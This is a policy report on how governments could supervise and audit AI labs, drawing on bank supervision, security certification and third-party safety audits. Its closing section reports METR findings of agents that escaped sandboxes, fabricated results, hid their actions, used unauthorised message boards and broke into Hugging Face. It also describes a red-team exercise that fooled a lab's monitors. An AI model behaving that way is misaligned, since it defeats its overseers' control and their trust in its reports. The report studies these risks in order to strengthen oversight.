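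The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which draws on nearly 90,000 documents, describes how the bank's traders hid some of their losses. At the start of the year they valued each contract near the middle of the range of prices quoted in the market. As losses grew, they picked prices nearer the favourable end. Somebody had quoted each price, so none looked false on its own, but together they concealed hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. In January the bank also adopted a new risk model that halved the measured risk of the traders' unit. The unit still breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in four months.

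The resident examiners missed most of this, partly because the bank stopped sending them data. Treasury & Risk (2013) reported that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, ordered staff to stop sending some of it because he thought it was too much for the OCC to have. The bank also cited a data breach as a reason for stopping. When Dimon learned that his finance chief had agreed to resume sending the data, he reportedly raised his voice in anger. The OCC's head examiner at the bank recalled another occasion when executives shouted at examiners and called them stupid.

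The OCC was also at fault. In 2010 it asked the Chief Investment Office to document its investment decisions, but the bank resisted and the OCC let the matter drop. It also failed to investigate the breached limits, which the bank disclosed in its regular risk reports. American Banker quotes the Senate investigators' conclusion that the bank dodged effective oversight until the size of the trades, the losses and press reports exposed it.

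In September 2013 American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million over the affair. The fines equaled about 4% of its 2012 profit and covered much more than the missing data. Withholding the reports probably cost the bank very little, at least until the trades became public.

A missing report is easy to notice if someone is assigned to look for it. Dunmore's officials could have software alert them when the daily computing log is an hour late, and the contract could treat an unexplained gap of more than a day as a breach. The officials would also need to know how Dunmore calculates each figure in the log, and to hear of any change in method before it takes effect. Otherwise the lab could lower a reported figure by changing how it is calculated, as JPMorgan did with its risk model.

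### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its mistakes. Beim (2014) told the Senate that William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, had invited him in 2009. Beim had free access to staff.

Beim's 27-page report described a culture in which examiners were afraid to speak up. Common Dreams (2014), reposting a ProPublica investigation, reports that managers sought consensus and put findings through so many layers of review that they lost their force. Bloomberg News quotes the report's finding that examiners often thought a "non-confrontational style" would help them get information. They had some reason to think so, since they depended on the bank's staff to explain its business, but they also became reluctant to press for changes. According to CU Times (2014), one supervisor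 told Beim he had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as an examiner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. Her superiors had doubts about a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander, and one of them called the deal "legal but shady". They decided to raise it with Goldman, but at the meeting they asked their main question so gently that it had no effect. Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors pressed her to soften the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

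Segarra argued in a lawsuit that the New York Fed fired her for doing what Beim recommended. The New York Fed strongly denied this, and a judge dismissed the case in 2014 because the law on bank whistleblowers did not cover her complaint. The recordings are still useful evidence because they captured how the officials talked when they did not expect an audience. They come from one team over a few months, soon after the New York Fed reorganised its supervision in 2011, so they cannot show whether the reforms worked later. *Senate Hearing 113-570* quotes a Fed official who promised in 2011 to raise serious concerns "forcefully" with senior managers. The Goldman meeting took place within about a year.

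The same thing could happen at an AI lab without anyone taking a bribe or hoping for a job there. Dunmore's engineers would know far more about their models than the officials would, and an official who felt embarrassed after asking them a naive question might stop asking questions.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its examiners had the information they needed. Its assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021, as technology start-ups deposited their money. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

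The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that the bank had 31 open demands for correction, about three times as many as similar banks had. In late 2021 examiners had found serious weaknesses in the bank's plans for a sudden loss of deposits. In 2022 the bank's own model showed that rising interest rates would hurt its earnings, and the bank changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

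Supervisors nevertheless rated the bank's management satisfactory until the summer of 2022. They then began drafting a memorandum of understanding but had not delivered it when the bank collapsed months later. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting and to avoid burdening banks. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it promptly fix the problems they found.

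A contract could reduce this kind of delay by setting automatic consequences for missed deadlines, like the shutdown conditions in a reactor's licence. Suppose officials give Dunmore 30 days to repair the monitoring of its AI agents. If it missed the deadline, Dunmore could not start new agents unless a senior official signed an extension and gave reasons. The restriction would take effect even if officials did nothing, whereas at Silicon Valley Bank their inaction let the problem continue. Officials might issue fewer demands if each one could halt work, so the contract should also allow milder warnings.

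### Remedies for capture

Bank supervisors have tried four main remedies for capture.

**Rotation.** The Federal Reserve requires the head of a large-bank team to move at least every five years, and the New York Fed applies the same limit to the rest of the team. Eisenbach and colleagues found that team heads had stayed at one firm for only about 2.3 years on average. The best evidence for bringing in new people is the Dallas district, where outsiders stopped the build-up of risk within weeks, although they also arrived in large numbers. But teams lose knowledge when people rotate out. The Federal Reserve's Inspector General reported in 2014 that New York Fed staff had identified risks in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office years before the losses. They planned to examine the office but never did, partly because turnover had left the team without people who remembered why the examination mattered.

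Federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they have recently supervised until a year after they leave the government. This cooling-off period is meant to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer. A 2014 study by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more regulators left for banks when enforcement was tough. This suggests that banks mainly hire them for their expertise, though it doesn't rule out favours in individual cases. A long ban on joining AI labs could do more harm than good, because the government already struggles to recruit people who could earn much more in industry.

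**Reviews across several banks.** Examiners can review many banks at once by asking them the same questions and comparing the answers. These reviews made up about half the work of the New York Fed's teams in 2014. A team that has grown used to one bank's habits will see that other banks do better, and no single team controls the conclusion. The government could do the same with its AI suppliers, for instance by asking each one in the same month what share of its internal agent sessions it monitors.

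**Work away from the bank.** The New York Fed's large-bank teams used to spend about 90% of their hours at the banks. By 2014 the share was about 55%, because the New York Fed was moving the teams to its own offices to make them more independent and help them share information. Remote access to the banks' systems had made the move practical. The OCC considered a similar change for its examiners, but Bloomberg News reported that the plan was dropped during President Trump's first term. Some research supports keeping examiners close to the banks. Hirtle and colleagues cite two studies in which banks took more risk after a nearby supervisory office closed, and Columbia SIPA reports that on-site examinations and proximity make supervisors' information more valuable.

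A second supervisor may be the most useful check. Federal and state officials take turns examining many state-chartered banks. In another 2014 study, Lucca, Seru, Trebbi and Sumit Agarwal found that federal officials gave the same banks lower ratings than state officials did. The difference shows that a rating depends partly on who gives it, which nobody would know if only one agency had examined the banks.

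In 2019 the Government Accountability Office reviewed the OCC's defences against capture and found that the agency had policies in place but could do more to address the risk. Reviews like this can check whether an agency has sensible safeguards and follows them, but not how much capture the safeguards prevent, because nobody has a good measure of capture. The case for most of these remedies therefore rests on common sense and a few indirect studies.

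### The changes since 2025

Bank supervision became narrower in 2025. In October the Federal Reserve told staff that it would shrink its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. In November it published instructions from Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. It also changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as well managed even if one of its three grades is mildly deficient. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, proposed in October to limit formal criticism mainly to practices that could cause material financial harm or that break the law.

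Supporters of the changes can point to Silicon Valley Bank. Its managers had 31 open demands from examiners, and the danger from rising interest rates did not stand out among them. A shorter list might have focused attention on the risk that destroyed the bank.

The London Whale case at JPMorgan is evidence against allowing examiners to object only to material financial harm. In 2010 the OCC asked the bank's Chief Investment Office to document its decisions. The request would have looked like paperwork, since the unit was making money at the time. Two years later the bank could not produce records showing what risks the trades were supposed to protect it against. An examiner under that limit would have found it hard to insist on those records in 2010.

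Like the empty seats on the nuclear safety board, these changes reduced oversight without a new law. A contract that fixes the number of officials at an AI lab and the reports they receive would protect oversight there while it lasts.

### Would the model suit AI labs?

Peter Wills proposed bank-style supervision of AI companies in a 2025 paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, and Michael Bennett has developed the argument. They want supervisors who can demand almost any information, use their own judgement about what to pursue, and monitor each company all year. Wills would let supervisors delay a model's release, require changes to the model, or withdraw it after release.

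Bennett draws on banking and nuclear power, the two industries that already have this kind of supervision. Firms can learn to pass a predictable test while ignoring its purpose, but it is harder to prepare for a supervisor who can ask about anything. Large banks are too complicated for an occasional visitor to understand, and their condition can worsen between visits. Constant supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents would do great harm and there are few firms to watch. Frontier AI meets all of these conditions. Like Apollo, Bennett worries about problems that arise long before a model is released.

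Bennett thinks supervisors could do much of their work remotely and don't need to be based at the lab. Nuclear inspectors have to look at physical equipment, but most evidence about a bank or an AI model is on a computer. Supervisors would go to the lab for sensitive work, such as studying the inside of a model, so that the model's weights never leave the lab.

The strongest part of the argument is that there are few firms. The New York Fed's teams at its largest firms average 22 people. Teams of that size at five labs would need 110 people, and finding that many with the right skills would be harder than paying them. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $33 million a year, about a sixth of the ceiling on one of the Pentagon's 2025 AI agreements.

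The main weakness in applying bank supervision to AI labs is the lack of agreed measures of risk. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum and later check how many of its loans went bad. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. Tests quickly become too easy, and a result may not hold for the next version of the model. Bennett accepts that measurement is immature but thinks this favours supervisors over fixed rules, because supervisors can adapt as knowledge improves.

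He is right about finding problems, because an official can notice that a lab has stopped running a test without being able to say exactly how dangerous the model is. Forcing a fix is harder. The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank hesitated even though they had capital ratios, stress tests and decades of bank failures to draw on. An official at Dunmore would have much less evidence that a model was too risky, and Dunmore's experts could give plausible reasons to disagree. Discretion would then favour whichever side was more confident, and the recordings from Goldman suggest that this may not be the supervisor.

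Nguyen and colleagues suggest certifying a company's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than one model at one moment. This suits a contract because officials can count much of what is relevant, even though they can't yet measure the danger itself. Dunmore could agree to monitor at least 99% of its agent sessions, repair a failed monitor within a day and run an agreed set of tests before each internal deployment. Officials would still need discretion to look beyond these conditions.

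The proposals that reached Washington in the summer of 2026 drew on securities regulation rather than bank supervision. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the securities industry funds and which oversees stockbrokers under a federal agency. Labs would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Nguyen and colleagues report that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same template. They warn that labs now decide release by release what outsiders may see, and they want each lab to commit to several years of funding and access, including access to unreleased models. Even with that access, a body that mainly tested models before release would miss much of what a bank examiner sees, such as the internal reports that managers read.

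## Security audits

Security is probably the easiest part of an AI lab's work to audit. An auditor can count the people who are able to copy a frontier model's weights, while there is no settled way to measure how dangerous the model is. Written security standards also exist, and the government has checked contractors against some of them for years. Some of those contractors cheated, and their cases show what an auditor has to guard against.

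### What the auditor examines

An auditor should first establish who can copy the weights. Suppose the security plan at Dunmore, the imaginary lab, lists 40 employees with this access. The auditor checks the storage system itself and finds 65 accounts that have it, nine of which belong to people who have left the company. The auditor also looks for spare copies because, as the research organisation RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a thief can take a poorly protected copy even if the lab's security is otherwise comprehensive.

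The auditor checks whether Dunmore looked into the backgrounds of the people it authorized before giving them access, and whether anyone would notice if they began to behave oddly. Suppliers need the same checks, since a cloud company or an outside contractor may hold passwords to Dunmore's systems.

Network separation is meant to stop someone who breaks into an office computer from reaching the machines that hold the weights. A lab can also limit how fast data leaves those machines. If Dunmore's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is ten megabytes a second, copying them takes more than two days. A security team that needs nine hours to notice the theft would lose about a sixth of the file. At a gigabyte a second, copying the whole file would take about half an hour. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought these limits were extremely useful and no great nuisance, while others thought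 they would be ineffective and would disrupt legitimate work.

The auditor visits the lab's buildings to inspect the locks, guards and visitor records, and checks whether the computers log every use of the model weights. A log is much less useful if the administrators whose actions it records can delete entries.

Auditors use four methods. They read the lab's policies and interview staff to find out whether people follow them. They then pick a sample of cases, such as 30 recent departures, and check how quickly the lab closed each person's account. Finally, they can hire a red team, specialists who try to break in with the lab's permission. The first three methods can confirm that security measures are in place, and the red team tests whether there is a way around them.

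### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and proposed five security levels (SLs) for protecting weights. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access logs |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
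| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, an elite outside red team, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

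RAND did not intend the levels as a standard that a lab could pass or fail. The experts mostly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. An auditor who certifies SL4 is therefore taking a side in this disagreement. RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that labs would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so.

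The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since started to turn the top level into detailed rules. In March it published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), with input from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, so that labs could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

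The draft uses the government's construction rules for rooms that hold classified material, but it lets the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the building. A government customer should want one of its own officials to give that approval. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

The ideas behind a model can be worth stealing, as well as its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five similar security levels for these ideas, some of which an employee could give away in a brief conversation. An audit that covered only the weights would not check how well the ideas are protected.

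### The Pentagon's certification and facility clearances

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and contractors assess themselves every year. Level 2 has 110 requirements from a federal standard called NIST SP 800-171. Some contractors can assess themselves at this level, and others need a certificate from an accredited private assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, and a government team assesses the contractor. The Pentagon began putting CMMC into new contracts in November 2025, and its schedule called for much wider use of outside certification from November 2026.

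RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3, so a CMMC Level 3 certificate would be useful evidence about an AI lab's security. But CMMC protects unclassified government information on a contractor's systems. A commercial model's weights belong to the lab, so the audit can leave out the machines that hold them. CMMC also doesn't apply to purchases of purely off-the-shelf products, and an agency would have to negotiate it into an "other transaction" agreement like those the labs signed in 2025.

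A company needs a facility clearance to hold classified information at its own site, and it can't continue its classified work if it loses that clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates who owns and controls the company, checks that its key managers have personal clearances, and later visits to review its security. The company must also appoint a security officer and run a programme to detect disloyal staff.

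These rules are stricter than CMMC, but their scope is just as narrow, because they protect only the government's secrets. A lab could have an excellent room for classified work in one building and train its commercial models under ordinary security next door. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in cloud computing. Federal agencies can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through government-approved cloud services, but the labs do not have to apply the full set of controls to the systems where they develop the models. An agency that wants an audit of those systems has to require one in its contract.

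### Self-assessment, certifiers and inspectors

Mitch and colleagues at RAND compared security rules in industries such as defence, health care, payment cards, chemicals and nuclear power. Their clearest finding is that companies often fail to meet the rules when nobody checks them. The health department at first relied mainly on health care companies to assess their own protection of patient records. When it started auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited a sample of contractors that had vouched for their own security, and found that some did not use multifactor login. The Pentagon responded by requiring many contractors to get outside certification.

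In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that outside certification at Level 2 would cost a company roughly $105,000 to $118,000 over three years, compared with roughly $37,000 to $49,000 for a self-assessment. Neither figure includes the much larger cost of fixing weak security. The difference is trivial for an AI lab with billions in revenue, but Mitch and colleagues report that security rules have kept some small firms out of defence work.

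Certifiers also make mistakes. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to certify businesses that handle payment cards and found that some tools missed known weaknesses, so businesses with serious flaws received certificates. A certifier may also hesitate to fail the company that pays it.

Government inspectors have more legal power but are often short of staff. The health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the government had 60 investigators to enforce them. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and its authority to enforce security rules at those plants expired in 2023. The programme that approves cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used unapproved ones.

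AI inspectors should have lighter workloads because there are so few frontier labs. Mitch and colleagues describe a possible system in which inspectors visit the lab, interview engineers and executives, and compare the security plan with what they see. Red teams from the National Security Agency or the government's cybersecurity agency, which already test defence contractors for free, would attack the lab's defences. A lab that failed might get 30 days to fix a critical fault. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and grow daily, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of revenue, which for Dunmore would be $200 million.

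They expect this system to give the best security and to burden the labs most. This is a judgement, because too little data is public to show which system has prevented the most break-ins. There is strong evidence against unchecked self-assessment, but much weaker evidence for preferring officials to private certifiers.

### The price of a false score

Defence contractors report their compliance with NIST SP 800-171 as a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, and the lowest possible score is -203. LOGZONE, which provides logistics services to the Navy, gave itself a perfect 110, but government assessors scored it at -170 when they checked, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026).

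LOGZONE, an Alabama defense contractor, settled allegations under the False Claims Act that it was out of compliance for almost four years, from May 2021 to March 2025. The Justice Department announced the settlement in June 2026 in *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The settlement contains no finding that the company was liable.

Other defence contractors have settled similar allegations:

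- Swiss Automation, which machines precision parts, paid about $420,000 in December 2025, as the lawyer Tirzah Lollar reports. The case concerned the protection of technical drawings.
- Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 in September 2026, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*.
- MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025. Defense and Munitions' *$4.6M warning shot* (2026) describes years of missing controls and an inaccurate self-score.
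- Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought the Raytheon business involved, paid $8.4 million in May 2025. A whistleblower started the case, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) cites as a warning to companies that buy defence contractors.

SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* notes that a false statement about security can make a company liable even if nobody has attacked it, and that whistleblowers increasingly bring these cases.

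These amounts would not deter a large AI lab. Dunmore, with $10 billion in yearly revenue, takes in $8.4 million in about seven hours. A court could award triple damages, but the government's loss is hard to prove if the model worked and nobody stole it. An agency could avoid this problem by stating in the contract how much the lab must pay for a false security statement.

### How guards prepared for a test at Y-12

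A live test can also be gamed. On 26 June 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant defended it against four mock attacks. A computer simulation had predicted that they would decisively lose two. They won all four, which made the federal site manager suspicious.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards taking part in a test had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. The guards denied that this had affected what they did or told others. The Inspector General concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

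Investigators then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at the Oak Ridge sites, which include Y-12. Several described cheating dating back to the mid-1980s. Managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, and whether there would be a diversion. Managers had also swapped in their best people and kept extra armed guards on standby. Participants wore sensors that registered simulated gunshots, and some guards had reportedly removed the batteries or covered the sensors with mud or Vaseline so they could not be "killed".

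Two employees of the guard contractor denied passing on secret details. The investigators found no documents to settle the matter, but they considered the contrary testimony credible and compelling. The contractor had a clear opportunity, because it helped plan the tests its own guards would take. It also had a motive, since the government judged its performance when setting its fee.

In 2005 the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that some guards at Oak Ridge had signed attendance sheets for refresher training they never received. An auditor who read only the sheets would have concluded that they had received it.

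The problem continued after the 2012 break-in. A month later, federal inspectors came to examine the guards and found a copy of the next day's written test in a patrol car. The federal security official at the site had said he was not qualified to review the test, so it had been sent to the contractor. Supervisors claimed they had not noticed that the document was labelled as a test key, but the Inspector General found this explanation "not to be credible", according to Oak Ridge Today.

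An AI lab could do much the same. If Dunmore knew that a red team would arrive on Monday and try to reach the weights through a certain data centre, it could put its best engineers on that shift, close unused accounts over the weekend and move sensitive files elsewhere. It could do all this and still answer the auditors' questions truthfully. The preparation would take its engineers a few days, and the only evidence might be unusually busy logs from the weekend.

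### Tests without warning

An unannounced test measures the security a lab has on an ordinary day. If the red team starts at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the auditor learns whether anybody is watching the alarms and whether that person knows whom to call. Because the test could come at any time, the lab can prepare only by keeping its defences up all year, which is what the government wants.

In the best-known example, from 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results. The screeners had written procedures and regular training, so an auditor who reviewed only the paperwork would have seen little sign of the problem.

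Complete surprise isn't always possible. A mock attack on a site with armed guards could get someone killed, so the guards have to know that an exercise is under way. Y-12's planners could still keep the target and the method secret. After 2000, the guard contractor also began recording where guards were at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions, which made it harder to bring in extra people. Each test cost $50,000 to $85,000, so the plant simulated most attacks on a computer.

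A test of an AI lab's computer defences is less dangerous, but two or three executives at Dunmore would have to know about it so that they could stop it if it threatened to interrupt a training run or if the security team was about to call the FBI. They should not be the managers whose work is being tested. The auditor can copy the staff rota and system settings at the start, then compare them with the previous month's to see whether someone revealed the test in advance.

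Announced tests are still useful because they can be more thorough. RAND's SL3 calls for a red team that has seen the lab's designs and code, which requires help from the lab's engineers. A sensible contract would pay for one long announced test and several short unannounced ones each year.

### One date and one scope

Passing a security audit means that the auditor was satisfied with certain systems at a certain time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because labs constantly change their models and software. They want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true.

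Suppose an auditor certifies Dunmore's main data centre in January. In March, Dunmore rents a second one and copies the weights there to serve more customers. The January certificate is still accurate for the first data centre, but it no longer shows how safe the weights are because it doesn't cover the second. Under a three-year cycle like CMMC's, the next full assessment could be almost three years away.

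The contract could require a new check whenever Dunmore moves weights to another site, gives a new supplier access to them or has a break-in. It could also require Dunmore to list every place where the weights exist, so that leaving one out would be a false statement. The list could still omit copies by mistake, so an auditor would need to search for any that nobody remembers.

### How secure the labs are now

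No frontier lab appears to have published an independent assessment of which RAND security level it meets. In *Security*, an undated talk, the head of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started parts of SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts them at roughly SL3. If these estimates are right, the labs could resist many criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service.

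The same article describes a lapse at Anthropic in April 2026. On the day the company began a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reached the model through access Anthropic had given an outside contractor. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident shows why an audit has to include suppliers.

The labs' own statements about security are hard to check. AI Lab Watch, a critical newsletter, reports that Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended security levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do, but had no mechanism for holding the company to them. Anthropic said it had adopted a security standard that protects its weights against most attackers. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explained in August 2025 that four leading labs had by then said their best models might help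 extremists make biological weapons. The labs' security claims matter because part of their case for releasing these models was that extremists couldn't steal the weights.

There is no public record of a government security audit of a frontier lab, though one could have taken place in secret, particularly at a lab that does classified work. The main publicly known federal review examines what a model can do, so a lab could pass it with weights that are easy to steal. Under an executive order of June 2026, officials can vet the national security risks of an advanced model for up to 30 days before its release, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Officials may also ask about security, but outsiders can't tell. The White House had no plans in August to publish the framework it uses for the review, according to Hess (2026), in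 *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

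## Outside auditors of safety claims

A lab also makes claims about its models' safety in its risk reports and in the documents it publishes with a new model. These claims are harder to audit than its security, and the lab currently usually chooses who checks them.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose Dunmore, the imaginary lab, tells the Pentagon that its new model's safeguards block at least 99% of requests for help with making a biological weapon. The auditor must first get Dunmore to specify the model version, which filters are on, and what counts as a request and as a block. Otherwise the lab could defend the figure later by changing a definition.

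The auditor then asks for the evidence behind the claim, including the test questions, the results of every run, the settings used, and records showing that Dunmore tested the version it is delivering. The auditor also interviews the people who ran the tests.

The auditor then runs its own tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the labs' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes between repeating a lab's tests and trying different methods. It says repetition can expose errors in the lab's procedure or show that the model reacts differently to small changes in wording. But repetition will miss anything the lab's questions missed, so the auditor also needs new questions.

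Say the auditor writes 300 requests that Dunmore has never seen. If the safeguards let through 1% of such requests, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will get through. If none gets through, the auditor can be fairly confident that the claim holds for requests of this kind. If 12 get through, the safeguards blocked only 96% and the claim fails. Dunmore may object that real criminals would be less inventive, so the two sides should agree beforehand on how skilled the imagined attacker is.

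Dunmore reads the draft report to correct factual errors and remove secrets. It has a good reason to remove the wording of the 12 successful requests, which criminals could copy, but it might also want to hide how many succeeded. The auditor should therefore see everything first and be free to tell readers whether the redactions hide anything important. For example, in March Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and METR's review (2026) covered the cuts Anthropic made for the public version.

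The audit ends in an opinion. Financial auditors have four to choose from: the accounts are sound, they are sound with stated exceptions, they are not sound, or the auditor could not get enough evidence to tell. An AI auditor needs the last option too, because an auditor who never received a log shouldn't have to either approve the claim or call it false. In May, METR published an unfavourable opinion on Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, but it did not conclude that the risk was high.

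Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators, and would give the public a summary or redacted version. A government customer should insist on the full report. The Pentagon would need to know which 12 requests succeeded in order to decide whether its own users could exploit the same weakness.

### Four levels of assurance

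How far a reader can rely on an auditor's opinion depends on what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from limited, where the auditor mostly takes the lab's word, to very high, where the auditor assumes that the lab may be cheating.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could catch | What could still escape | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
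| Limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of one model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, computing records, interviews across the lab | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
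| High | Years; full access to all models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large secret training runs | Rigged monitoring, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

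In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described the limited level as the best anyone had achieved in AI. They recommended it as the minimum for all frontier models, with the moderate level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought that with enough investment the high level might be possible by early 2027 and the very high level by late 2027. The costs are loose estimates, and several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could be hired to do the audits.

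A customer that distrusts its supplier needs at least the high level, because at the moderate level the auditor assumes that the lab isn't lying and that the samples are typical. Dunmore's contract bars undisclosed training runs, but a moderate audit could easily miss one because the auditor checks only some of the computing records. METR acknowledged in one of its own reviews in 2025 that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

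Even an honest lab can pass an audit that misleads its customers. Brundage and colleagues point out that a lab runs many versions of its models, including previews, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might accurately report that the public version is well controlled and never look at the riskier ones. This matters to the Pentagon because a model adapted for military use may refuse fewer requests than the public version.

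### Who sets the terms of access

Evaluators and labs have each proposed terms for outside evaluations. In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, which later organised the open letter on embedded evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. With a common minimum, evaluators don't have to negotiate every term from scratch, and readers can ask whether a published evaluation met it. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and an evaluator with good access can still run poor tests.

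The Frontier Model Forum would leave more to the labs. In its description of current practice, developers bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and the assessors add to the lab's internal work without replacing it. The Forum reasonably argues that few organisations can do this work well and that their methods differ too much to compare easily. But a lab that controls the timing and depth can invite the auditor after the release, or offer the model it is least worried about.

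OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER bill's independent audits, but it set much narrower terms for a voluntary investigation last summer.

### What METR was allowed to see

METR had unusually broad access to four leading labs for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. It negotiated agreements with the companies, gave each one a private report and published a joint one, according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026). METR used the companies' internal models and received information on how staff used AI agents, how the companies monitored them, and incidents that the public didn't know about.

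METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of their sandboxes, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was that agents inside the labs plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

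During a three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring, a METR researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

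Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning is genuine. To judge whether it was, METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look readable. An auditor at the high level would also check the training data.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let outsiders investigate one incident in depth but limited what they could ask. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The questions did not cover how the behaviour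 arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. A government deciding whether to keep using OpenAI's models would want all of these answers.

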